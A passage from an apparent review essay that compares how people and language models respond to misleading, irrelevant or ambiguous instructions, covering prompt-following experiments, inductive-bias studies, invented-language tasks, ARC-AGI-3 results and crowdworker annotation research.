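In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption. The team included both people who wrote the earlier paper and reused 22 of its prompts with light edits. They combined each prompt with several pairs of texts, chosen by hand to be easy, to make 194 different items.

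| Type | Example of the words added to the two texts | Prompts | Pairs of texts per prompt | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that ...? | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Misleading | Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news? | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Empty | (none) | 2 | 12 | 24 |

The team collected 597 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants answered yes or no to five items without feedback. The first was the test item and the other four were controls. The controls came afterwards because someone who has just answered a clear question about inference might treat an unclear one the same way. Two controls checked whether participants could do the kind of task that the misleading prompts describe, and two checked whether they could do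 the inference task itself.

The researchers excluded 93 people who finished all five items in under 33 seconds, which left 504. Including them moved the scores towards 50%, as one would expect from careless answers, but did not change the overall pattern.

For the misleading instructions, Webson and colleagues chose pairs of texts for which following the instruction and judging whether the second text follows from the passage give opposite answers, so that the answer shows which task the participant did. A passage about opera with a second text that does not follow from it would not work with an instruction asking whether the passage is sports news, because the right answer to both tasks is "no". In one item they used, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female a doe, the second text calls a female rabbit a buck, and the instruction asks whether the two have many similar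 words. A participant who compares the words will answer "yes", and one who judges the inference will answer "no".

Every misleading item is therefore a disambiguating item. The researchers scored all answers on the inference task, so a low score on these items means that the participant followed the instruction.

### People followed misleading instructions more than most models did

People mostly followed the misleading instructions. T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, tended to do the inference task regardless, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its behaviour varied a lot from prompt to prompt. When asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0 on the inference task, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, and T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1.

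A model's score on a single misleading prompt can reflect a bias towards "yes" or "no". For all five pairs under the same-meaning prompt, the right answer was "no" for meaning and "yes" for inference, so a model that leans towards "yes" would appear to be doing inference. The answers were reversed under other prompts, including the one about similar words, so the pattern across all ten prompts is more trustworthy than the score on any one of them.

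Some people did not follow instructions exactly either. Of the 504 participants, 384 got both inference controls right, but only 238 got both of the other controls right, even though these were simple questions, such as whether a paragraph was in French. Those 238 also followed misleading instructions most reliably on the test item. The human average seems to combine one group that takes instructions literally with another that reads them loosely or makes mistakes.

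Surprisingly, people did about as well on the inference task with an irrelevant remark as with a proper question. They scored 0.79 with the remark about Middle English, a prompt on which 72% had seemed hard to imagine for a human. T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 0.83 with it, GPT-4 scored 0.75 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.67. Each model saw only 12 items with this prompt, so the best and worst models differ by two items. The human score comes from roughly 31 people and has a margin of error of about 14 points. These samples are too small to show whether people or models do better, but they show that people do better with irrelevant instructions than had been assumed.

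The rest of the assumption was correct, since people did better with instructive prompts than with misleading or empty ones. Webson and Pavlick's doubts about the models of the time therefore still apply to misleading instructions, which people followed but most of the models did not. For irrelevant instructions, Webson and colleagues now consider the models' behaviour more a feature than a bug.

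### Default tasks

A default task is the one a participant does when the instructions don't make clear which task to do. Webson and colleagues suggest that inference was people's default task. Had people guessed instead, they would have scored near 0.5, since the correct answer was "yes" for half of the pairs and "no" for the other half.

People without usable instructions still behave systematically, much as they relied on the negation in AmbiBench's withheld-category condition. An unclear instruction therefore appears to do more harm when the intended task isn't the one people default to. For example, suppose a passage implies a second text but doesn't mean the same thing, and the remark about zoning is placed between them. A person who defaults to inference says "yes", which is right if the experimenter wanted inference and wrong if the experimenter wanted to know whether the texts were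 paraphrases.

A default can also lead people to answer a question that has no answer. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1980 French study that told children a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain is. Among first- and second-graders, 78% computed an answer from the two numbers, such as 36. The children may have known that this made no sense, but combining the numbers is the usual thing to do in a mathematics lesson.

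Strohmaier and colleagues also gave 27 nonsensical problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The models declined to answer about a third of the time, mostly on problems like the captain problem, where the question plainly has nothing to do with the numbers. When the flaw was less obvious, they often calculated an answer anyway. The reasoning model o3 did so in 29% of its answers to nonsensical problems. Children did not work on the same set, so these results can't show whether children or models make this mistake more often.

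### Is inference an unusually natural default?

Webson and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Deciding whether a statement is true given a passage may come more naturally to people than judging sentiment or paraphrase, and they might not fall back on another task so neatly. Webson and colleagues reply that inference was one of the few tasks missing from the T0 models' training, which makes it a fair test for those models. They add that a natural default is the hardest kind to override, so if people follow a misleading instruction instead of defaulting to inference, they probably follow instructions in general.

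The reply works for the misleading instructions but not for the irrelevant ones. People scored well after an irrelevant instruction because the task they defaulted to happened to be the one the experimenters scored, and they might have scored much lower on a less natural task.

The layout of the irrelevant prompts may have helped participants too, since only the remark in them was irrelevant. The second text was in quotation marks, followed by a question mark, and participants had been told at the start to expect a yes-or-no question on every page. A participant who read a passage, a complaint about zoning and then *"La Scala opera house is located in Milan, Italy"?* had only one question to answer. The empty prompts had neither the quotation marks nor the question mark, and people did worse on them. Webson and Pavlick had already noticed that punctuation had a large effect on models when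 the prompt was irrelevant.

Some participants may also have learned the default from earlier paid studies. In one pilot, Webson and colleagues recruited 29 people who had never taken part in language research on Mechanical Turk. They did better on inference than 67 unscreened people in an earlier pilot when the instruction called for it, and far worse when the instruction was misleading. This suggests that they followed the instructions more closely. The researchers considered the result inconclusive and did not screen participants in the main study.

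### What people do over 32 items

A participant who answers only one question has little chance to work out what the experimenter wants. In an appendix, Webson and colleagues describe a pilot in which undergraduates answered 32 items in a row, all with the same instruction. Eight of the students were told after each item whether their answer was correct for the inference task, while others got no feedback.

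Students given an irrelevant instruction scored almost the same with or without feedback. Their scores were close to the perfect score of the one student given a proper instruction. One student given an irrelevant instruction found the repeated sentence confusing but decided that it "didn't seem relevant".

When the instruction asked about paraphrase, students judged paraphrase and did badly on inference unless they got feedback, in which case they soon reinterpreted the instruction to fit the feedback. One student noticed that the second text could leave out major details and still count as correct, which is how inference differs from paraphrase.

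The instruction to judge grammar had the oddest effects. One student who got feedback worked out that the real task was to judge whether the statement was true given the passage, while another never settled on a single task and scored much lower. Students without feedback noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical, which made the question seem pointless. One of them decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement" and answered on that basis.

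The pilot had too few students to establish how common any of these reactions are, but it did find people using the items as evidence about the instruction and stretching the meaning of a word when its ordinary meaning would make the task trivial. The models in Webson and Pavlick's experiments also adapted to labelled examples despite misleading prompts, so people and models seem to differ less when they see several examples than when they see a single item. Webson and colleagues conclude that tests with several examples probably measure what a model can do better, since a single question with no warm-up is unusual for people too.

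### Newer models and instructions that go against habit

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment with people and current models, but there is newer evidence on whether models can set aside a familiar task when told to.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, instructed models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. As in the misleading condition of 2023, following the instruction gives a different answer from doing the usual task. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on questions each could answer correctly when asked normally, and counted how often each still gave the usual answer. On a reading test for middle-school students, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion weights, did so 95.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the largest, with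 27 billion. The trend was similar on most of the other tests, though on one set of arithmetic problems the largest model failed to follow the instruction more often than a model a third its size. The tendency of models from 2021 to 2023 to ignore such instructions therefore looks largely like a limitation of weaker models. The study had no human participants.

Two other papers test models, but not humans, on prompts with contradictory instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests whether models detect and resolve conflicts between a user's requirements. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) adds 9,840 control trials in which the model receives only one of the two conflicting instructions. This control is useful because a model that ignores an instruction in a conflict might have ignored it anyway.

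In the Stroop test, a person might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. The instruction is clear, but the habit of reading interferes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version, with a written colour label instead of ink. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they didn't. In published data from people who took the original test, it fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models' drop was therefore 32 points larger on average, but among the nine models with at least 27 billion weights it was only about 4 points larger, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is also rough, because the people saw real colours and had to respond quickly, while the models read text without a time limit.

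Models seem to find long lists harder. In another Stroop study, which SciTechDaily attributes to researchers led by Suketu Patel, models had to name the colours of many words in a row. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with five words to 15% with forty, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. People can keep naming colours through long lists. A model may follow an unusual instruction at first but return to its usual behaviour as the task goes on.

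### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 30 riddles from the internet and on altered versions with a few words changed to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is simply that three days have passed. Nothing in the prompt indicated whether to look for a trick, so the answers help show what people and models assume by default. One hundred adults answered six items each, and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered all 60 items ten times.

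| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |

Models looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles, while people did so in only 11.6%. Each group's default therefore worked well on one kind of item and badly on the other. Averaged over both kinds, their scores were similar, at 65.8% for people and 67.9% for models.

The models' default seems to come partly from memory. When Fascendini and colleagues gave them the opening of a genuine riddle, some could complete as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more likely they were to solve it and the less likely they were to solve its altered version. The researchers removed this advantage for people by excluding their answers to riddles they already knew, so the scores on genuine riddles are a poor comparison of people's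 and models' ability.

The altered riddles are a fairer test, but some of them are odd questions, such as what to call a fly with wings. The researchers also decided only after seeing the answers to accept any that were logically valid, though the pattern was the same under the stricter scoring they had planned. More importantly, all nine models answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning had brought the best models close to the ideal learner in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, and it might also help a model work out that Friday plus three days is Monday.

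## Which rule people and models infer when the examples fit several

The average score of about 50% on AmbiBench's withheld-category prompts does not show whether participants preferred one rule to the other. To measure that preference, an experimenter can give examples that all fit two rules, then test only with disambiguating items, on which the two rules give different answers. Neither rule is the intended one, so no answer counts as correct, and the experimenter records which rule each answer follows.

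### Accuracy on a rule

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, used this design on language models. They define a model's accuracy on a rule $h$ as the share of test items that the model labels as $h$ would. For $N$ test items $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model that gives the answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_N)$,

$$\text{accuracy on } h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = h(x_i)],$$

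where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The only labels are 0 and 1, and the two rules disagree on every test item, so whatever the model answers, it agrees with exactly one of them. The two accuracies therefore always sum to 1.

In one prompt, every example labelled 1 is a positive film review and every example labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the labels could depend on sentiment or on topic. Positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews can show which rule a person or model inferred, because the two rules label them differently.

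| Test review | Sentiment rule | Topic rule | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly waiters and a superb dessert | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The plot made no sense | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two hours of wooden acting | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This model's accuracy is 3/4 on the sentiment rule and 1/4 on the topic rule, so it leans towards sentiment.

An even split is harder to interpret. Half of the test items are 1 under the first rule and half are 1 under the second, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. A model might always answer 0 because it inferred the rule "1 for a positive film review, 0 for anything else", which also fits all of the examples and makes every test item a 0. A score near 50% can therefore come from a model that consistently follows a rule the experimenter did not think of.

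Ordinary accuracy mixes a participant's preference with the preferences of whoever writes the tasks. Suppose authors intend rule $h_1$ with probability $q$, and a participant's accuracy on $h_1$ is $a$. On disambiguating items, the participant's expected accuracy at the intended task is

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

If $q$ is 1/2, the score is 1/2 for every value of $a$, as happened in AmbiBench. If nine authors in ten intend $h_1$, a participant with $a = 0.95$ scores 86% and one with $a = 0.5$ scores 50%, although both have the same information about the task. The one author in ten who intends $h_2$ gets the intended answer from the first participant only 5% of the time, which the overall score of 86% doesn't show.

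### The preferences of two early models

Si and colleagues tested OpenAI's plain davinci and the feedback-trained text-davinci-002 in January 2023. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight with each label, and no instruction. The labels always fit two rules, one based on the task the dataset was built for and the other on a different property of the text, such as its length or final punctuation mark. The datasets covered four families of tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments, natural language inference, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers used 1,200 test items and averaged the results over three random sets of examples.

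Both models generally strongly preferred sentiment over alternatives such as the length of a review or whether it contained the word "food". On the toxic comments, neither model clearly preferred either toxicity or alternatives such as the gender or religion mentioned in the comment.

The models differed on tasks that involve a pair of texts. On natural language inference, davinci followed most of the alternatives at least as often as inference, while text-davinci-002 favoured inference over every alternative. The table gives each model's accuracy on the alternative rule.

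| Alternative to inference | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government document or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government document or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Which of the two texts is longer | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Whether the second text has a negation | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Whether the two texts share their words | 69.5% | 39.2% |

Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's extra training may have included similar tasks. This is a simpler explanation than that human feedback training taught it to guess what people want. A model that has practised natural language inference may just recognise the material, and it would then follow the same rule even for a user who wanted to separate government documents from fiction. Differences in the models' original training data could also matter, as in AmbiBench.

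These scores are weak evidence about what current models prefer, but newer models' answers to the altered riddles show that strong preferences remain.

### Steering a model towards the rule it likes less

A strong preference does little harm if the user can override it. Si and colleagues tried four ways of doing so, one at a time:

- **Label words:** replace 0 and 1 with words that hint at the rule, such as "short" and "long".
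- **Instruction:** name the relevant feature at the start of the prompt and tell the model to use it.
- **Explanation:** add a sentence to each example, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
- **Disambiguating examples:** replace half of the 16 examples with ones that fit only the intended rule.

The table shows the average accuracy on whichever rule the researchers were steering towards.

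| | davinci, towards dataset's rule | text-davinci-002, towards dataset's rule | davinci, towards alternative | text-davinci-002, towards alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Disambiguating examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

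(A model's two starting points don't sum to 100% because the averages for the dataset's rule leave out the sentiment tasks, on which both models already followed it.)

Instructions made almost no difference to davinci but a large difference to text-davinci-002, as expected of a model trained to follow them. In the last column, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative rule 30.5% of the time without help, and even the best method raised this only to 64.3%.

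With eight disambiguating examples in the prompt, the model answered correctly 51.6% of the time. One such example would be enough for an ideal learner choosing between the two rules, yet the model still gave the other rule's answer almost half of the time. So a preference revealed by ambiguous examples can persist as an ordinary error even when the prompt is no longer ambiguous.

The averages combine very different results for different rules. With suitable label words, text-davinci-002 separated government documents from fiction 95.5% of the time. But when the intended rule was whether the two texts shared their words, label words and the instruction each lowered its accuracy slightly, and no method raised it above 52%. Si and colleagues conclude that it is hard to steer models towards features unrelated to meaning.

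This could partly be because the model was unable to apply the rule. A model that cannot reliably tell whether two texts share their words will score badly on that rule even if it tends to favor it. Davinci followed the rule 69.5% of the time with no steering, so a model of that generation could detect the feature to some extent, but the experiment did not measure how well text-davinci-002 could apply each rule when no other rule competed with it. AmbiBench mostly avoided this problem by using features that are easy to detect.

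### What people assume about an invented language

Si and colleagues had no human participants, and people who sorted the same reviews would draw on their past experience of reading reviews. Invented words reduce the influence of such experience. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) asked 29 online participants to respond with rows of coloured circles to seven instructions in a made-up language, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif". The participants saw no examples. They knew that many answers were reasonable, and they could revise their answers until the whole set seemed consistent.

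People had no evidence to go on, so any set of answers would have fit, but their answers were far from random. Twenty-seven of the 29 people gave a different answer to each instruction, which Lake and Baroni connect to mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words have different meanings. Twenty-three kept the circles in the same order as the words, and 18 used exactly one circle for each word. Seventeen did all three. For instance, someone who decided that "fep" was red and "wif" was blue would answer "fep wif" with a red circle followed by a blue one.

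In a version with examples, another 25 people saw 14 instructions with the right circles and then had to work out the circles for ten new ones. Some words did not name colours. "Fep" meant "repeat the previous colour three times", and "kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. In 24.4% of their errors, they used one circle per word, as if "fep" were another colour.

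That is only about one answer in twenty, but the examples, which stayed on the screen throughout, had ruled this reading out. So people, too, can hold on to a preferred rule against the evidence. The tasks are too different to compare this rate with text-davinci-002's.

People can also give up a preference when the situation makes it less sensible. Lake and Baroni's supplement describes another experiment, with 22 people, in which each trial gave the meanings of a few words and asked about one instruction. In the simplest trial, participants learned which colour "dax" stood for and then chose between two colours for the meaning of "zup". Twenty of the 22 gave "zup" a different meaning from "dax".

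Over all six trials of this type, however, only 68.2% of answers kept the meanings distinct. People dropped the assumption that different words have different meanings more readily when the examples already included words that shared a meaning, and when six colours were available. Lake and Baroni conjecture that with five unused colours, the assumption narrows the choice so little that participants decide the experimenter can't expect them to rely on it. In other trials, all the available colours already belonged to words, so participants had to either reuse a colour or give one word a more complex meaning, and the 66 answers split evenly between the two.

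Lake and Baroni also gave the task with examples to GPT-4. Its best score was 58%, with the examples ordered from shortest to longest and all ten questions in one prompt. With the examples in random order, it scored 14%. People had an advantage because they learned the words in stages and received feedback while studying the examples. These results are also early, and they measure how well GPT-4 learned the language rather than what it would assume about an unfamiliar one.

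The number game is a better comparison for preferences themselves. After seeing 16, a player who follows a mathematical rule might accept 64, because both are powers of two, while a player who goes by similarity might accept 17. The models' reliance on rules in Bazigaran and Sohn's experiment is this kind of preference.

### Matching preferences without a matching mechanism

A model that prefers the same rule as people may do so for a different reason. Someone might sort reviews by sentiment because the point of a review is to give an opinion, and a model might do so because it has seen thousands of reviews next to their star ratings. Their answers to the film and restaurant reviews would look the same until the situation changed, for example if the prompt came from a librarian filing reviews by subject.

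Lake and Baroni trained a small neural network with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 sets of examples and questions from randomly generated languages. The training answers included the mistakes people tend to make, at about the rate people make them. On the task with examples, 82.4% of the network's answers were correct, compared with 80.7% of people's. Lake and Baroni also trained the network on people's answers to the task without examples. Finally, they gave a version trained for both tasks the trials from the further experiment, which were new to it.

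| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples (network trained on this task)** | | |
| One circle per word | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Circles in the order of the words | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| A different answer to each instruction | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| **Further experiment (new to the network)** | | |
| Distinct meanings for distinct words | 68.2% | 98.0% |
| Circles in the order of the words | 93.9% | 66.7% |

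On the task it had trained for, the network's preferences were close to people's. On the new trials, it almost always kept word meanings distinct, whatever the examples suggested, and it was much less consistent than people about word order. It had learned the preference for distinct meanings but not when people abandon it. The test was hard because this version could not take the number of available colours into account, except by avoiding the missing ones. When Lake and Baroni trained a version on people's answers to these trials, its figures became 68.6% and 93.8%, almost identical to the human ones. Since the network can match either pattern depending on its training data, its agreement with people is little evidence that it reaches its answers the way they do.

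Two different mechanisms can also predict people's answers equally well. Lake and Baroni compared several models by the probability each assigned to all of the human answers on the task with examples. One was a conventional program that contained the true grammar of the language and occasionally made the typical human errors. Its log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability, where closer to zero is better) was −357.2, and the network's was −358.1, which Lake and Baroni treat as a tie. Only the program has explicit rules, yet the human answers to this task can't show which of the two is more like a person.

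Comparing people and models over the course of learning is more demanding. Loo and colleagues did this for the rules about coloured shapes. Partway through a list, the labels so far often fit several rules. If most people favour a wrong one, their accuracy drops suddenly at the next object where it gives a different label from the true rule. That object is, by chance, a disambiguating item. A model whose accuracy drops at the same objects has probably favoured a similar wrong rule, which its final score would not show.

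Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers to some of the lists and then tested it on others. Compared object by object, its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variance in people's answers. Another copy, fine-tuned on the correct labels, became more accurate at the task but accounted for only 57.6% of the variance.

The resemblance extended to 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, as long as these used familiar logical elements. It did not extend to rules about which colour the majority or minority of the objects had, where the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly as it had before fine-tuning. The model still could not learn some rules. On "same colour as another object", for example, people's accuracy became high by the end of the list, while the model's stayed close to chance.

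When the true rule depended on the other objects in a set, GPT-4 also gave long-winded approximations. For "the only blue object", its final rule was "small blue rectangle or triangle", which accounted for 82% of the labels it had seen. In the sample that Loo and colleagues checked, all of the true rules compared an object with the others in its set, but none of GPT-4's final rules did. GPT-4 seemed to combine features of objects that had received the label before.

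Loo and colleagues point out that people may do something similar, although it looks unlike human reasoning. Someone learning to sort shapes might reasonably not expect a rule as odd as "same colour as all other objects of the same shape", and might also piece together an approximation.

### Games without instructions

The participants in all of these experiments could not choose their examples, but players can test their guesses in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played games they had never seen before, with the same information as the models. At least two people beat each game, so the foundation calls the games fully solvable by humans. On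 the 25 public games, however, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median person who completed that level. In March 2026, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, although the human baseline was somewhat stricter then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, from November 2026, are 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize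 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed its reasoning preserved to reach 100%.

That setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were just thinking. If anything, the baseline overstates human performance, because the median leaves out everyone who got stuck. The best models are now better than most people at discovering an unstated rule when they can experiment. The scores don't show whether people and models start from the same guesses, since a player who begins with the wrong idea and quickly drops it can still finish in few moves. The foundation has published step-by-step records of people's attempts at the public games, and comparing the opening moves in those records with the models' could help answer that.

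## How unclear instructions affect paid annotators

In the experiments so far, researchers made instructions unclear on purpose. Paid annotators get unclear instructions in their ordinary work, where the requester (the person who posts a task) can refuse to pay for answers that misinterpret the task.

### How common unclear tasks are, and what they cost

For *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) surveyed 100 workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid jobs. About half estimated that at most 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, 37% put the share between 31% and 60%, and 14% put it above 60%. About 27% said they still completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across.

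The team then took 7,100 tasks from Amazon Mechanical Turk and had five workers rate the clarity of each from 1 to 5. The average was 3.77, with a standard deviation of 0.53. Clarity did not correlate with complexity, which supports treating ambiguity and difficulty as separate problems. A program trained on the ratings predicted a task's clarity with an average error of 0.4 points. Gadiraju and colleagues consider this accurate, but guessing 3.77 for every task would give an average error of about 0.42 if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped.

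These workers rated the tasks without doing them, so their ratings can't show how much unclear instructions reduce accuracy. Most of the surveyed workers believed that clarity affected their performance, but this is only their impression.

Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, wrote eight versions of the instructions for a single task, in which workers had to extract information from a picture and enter shortened web addresses. The control version broke seven common guidelines for writing instructions. Each of the other seven followed just one of these guidelines, such as giving examples or naming the tools to use. Fifteen workers did the task with each version.

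Accuracy was 30 percentage points higher than in the control when the instructions named the tools, and 20 points higher when they gave examples. Neither difference was statistically significant, because with such small groups the threshold was 32 points. The version that named the tools did significantly better, by 50 points, than a version whose only improvement was that no question depended on the answer to another. Many workers had failed to shorten the web addresses, and the tools and examples both related to that step, so the gain may come from knowing how to do the task more than from knowing which task the requester wanted.

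When the instructions explained how the requester would decide whether to accept an answer, the share of workers who took the task after seeing it fell by 45 percentage points, probably because the instructions were about twice as long. More detailed instructions can therefore change both who does a task and how well they do it.

Wu and Quinn had workers rate the instructions for 135 real tasks. The average score was 4.10 out of 5, higher than they had expected. They suspect that requesters who write bad instructions get bad data and leave the site, so a sample of current tasks has better instructions than beginners would write.

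### Finding the unclear cases in advance

A requester often can't tell which cases an instruction leaves open. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, had workers look for them before the labelling began. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Workers read an instruction such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the web for a picture that it does not settle, and describe the problem in a short tag, such as "toy dog".
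2. The requester chooses some of these cases and decides whether each counts.
3. Other workers label the actual images, with the decided cases added to their instructions.

The search for unclear cases works better when workers can see what others have found. Of the 15 workers who could, 14 submitted a plausible unclear case, compared with 9 of the 15 who searched alone. Some cases surprised the researchers. One worker tagged a chihuahua as a "toy dog", which the researchers learned is also a name for small breeds.

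The test of the last stage used three questions, each with two possible intentions, which made six tasks on the same 40 images. Nine workers did each task in each condition. The table shows their accuracy in per cent. The last three columns are for instructions that included unclear cases as images, as tags or as both.

| Question | What counts as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Images | Tags | Both |
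|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals similar to dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Toys, cartoons, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
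| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy rose from 72% without examples to 78% with random examples, 86% with images of unclear cases, and 89% with either tags alone or tags and images together. Accuracy was higher with tags than with images on every task. Tags alone did very slightly better on average than tags with images, which surprised the researchers, but the combination did better on two of the tasks.

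Without examples, workers asked about toy dogs scored 92.9% when the requester meant children's toys and 69.1% when the requester meant small breeds. Both groups had the same question and the same images, so most of this gap comes from what the requester meant, not from the workers' ability. Asking more workers would not have helped with the less natural intentions. In two of the tasks, most of the nine workers tended to be wrong about the ambiguous images even after seeing random examples.

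When wolves and foxes counted as dogs, workers without examples labelled 37% of such animals correctly. Images of unclear cases raised this to 44%, and tags raised it to 74%. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of telling species apart, but a worker who mistook a wolf for a dog would have correctly answered "yes". It seems more likely that workers recognised the animals but kept to the ordinary meaning of "dog". Tags may have corrected this better than images because they state the requester's rule in general terms.

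Workers also applied the rules to new cases. In the same task, those who learned that robot dogs did not count were right about stuffed toys at least 89% of the time, up from 22%, although none of their examples included a stuffed toy.

The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers chose the 40 images to include many unclear cases, some of which workers had found in the first stage. Few dog pictures in a typical photo collection show robot dogs or dog statues.

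### Acting on a guess

Workers who can't reach the requester have to guess what unclear instructions mean. In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) tested how good such guesses are, using 34 web-search tasks with 65 planted ambiguities. One task was to find the release date of "the Harry Potter movie", with no indication of which film. They assigned each of 304 workers to one of five conditions.

In the control condition, workers had no way to clarify the instructions, and 39% of their answers were correct. In two other conditions, workers could either write a question with their best guess at its answer or edit the instruction to match what they thought it meant. They then continued as if their guess were right, and 40% to 41% of their answers were correct. In the last two conditions, workers could do the same things but waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct their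 guess, and 63% to 64% of their answers were correct.

Stating a guess therefore made almost no difference, while hearing from the requester added more than 20 points. Unconfirmed guesses also became part of the instructions for later workers, so a wrong guess could spread. Manam and Quinn report that workers noticed most of the ambiguities but often chose the wrong reading. Some of these choices made sense where the worker lived. When workers had to give the price of a phone in an unspecified currency, those in the United States answered in dollars and those in India in rupees.

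The experiment varied the workers' access to clarification, but no group started with unambiguous instructions, so the results don't show how many of the remaining errors were ordinary search mistakes.

### Detailed instructions that lowered agreement

Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, found that more detailed instructions increased disagreement among annotators, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They randomly assigned 106 online workers to two groups of 53, and both groups labelled the same 252 sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. The sentences, a collection called AmbiSent, belonged to nine types that are hard to label, including sarcasm and sentences with two conflicting opinions.

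One group had a few lines of instructions with two examples. The other had a definition of sentiment, three examples for each label, and rules for all nine types. Under one rule, if a sentence praises one thing and criticises another, the stronger feeling decides the label, so "The food was excellent, although the service was slow" is positive. A week later, both groups labelled 72 of the sentences again.

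| | Detailed instructions | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Annotators repeating their own label | 76.8% | 80.2% |
| Individual labels that matched the intended one | 70% | 67% |
| Majority labels that matched the intended one | 86% | 79% |

The difference in alpha is statistically significant, but the difference in self-agreement could be due to chance. So the detailed instructions made the labels somewhat more accurate, but the annotators agreed less with each other.

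The sentences with two conflicting opinions explain much of this. When the rules called for "positive" or "negative", over 90% of the minimal group chose "mixed" instead. In the detailed group, about 50% still chose "mixed" and about 40% followed the rule. Suppose that, in the minimal group, exactly 90% choose "mixed" and the other 10% choose the intended label. Two annotators drawn at random then agree with probability

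$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82,$$

although only one in ten is right. If the detailed instructions change the split to 50% "mixed", 40% intended and 10% something else, the probability becomes

$$0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42.$$

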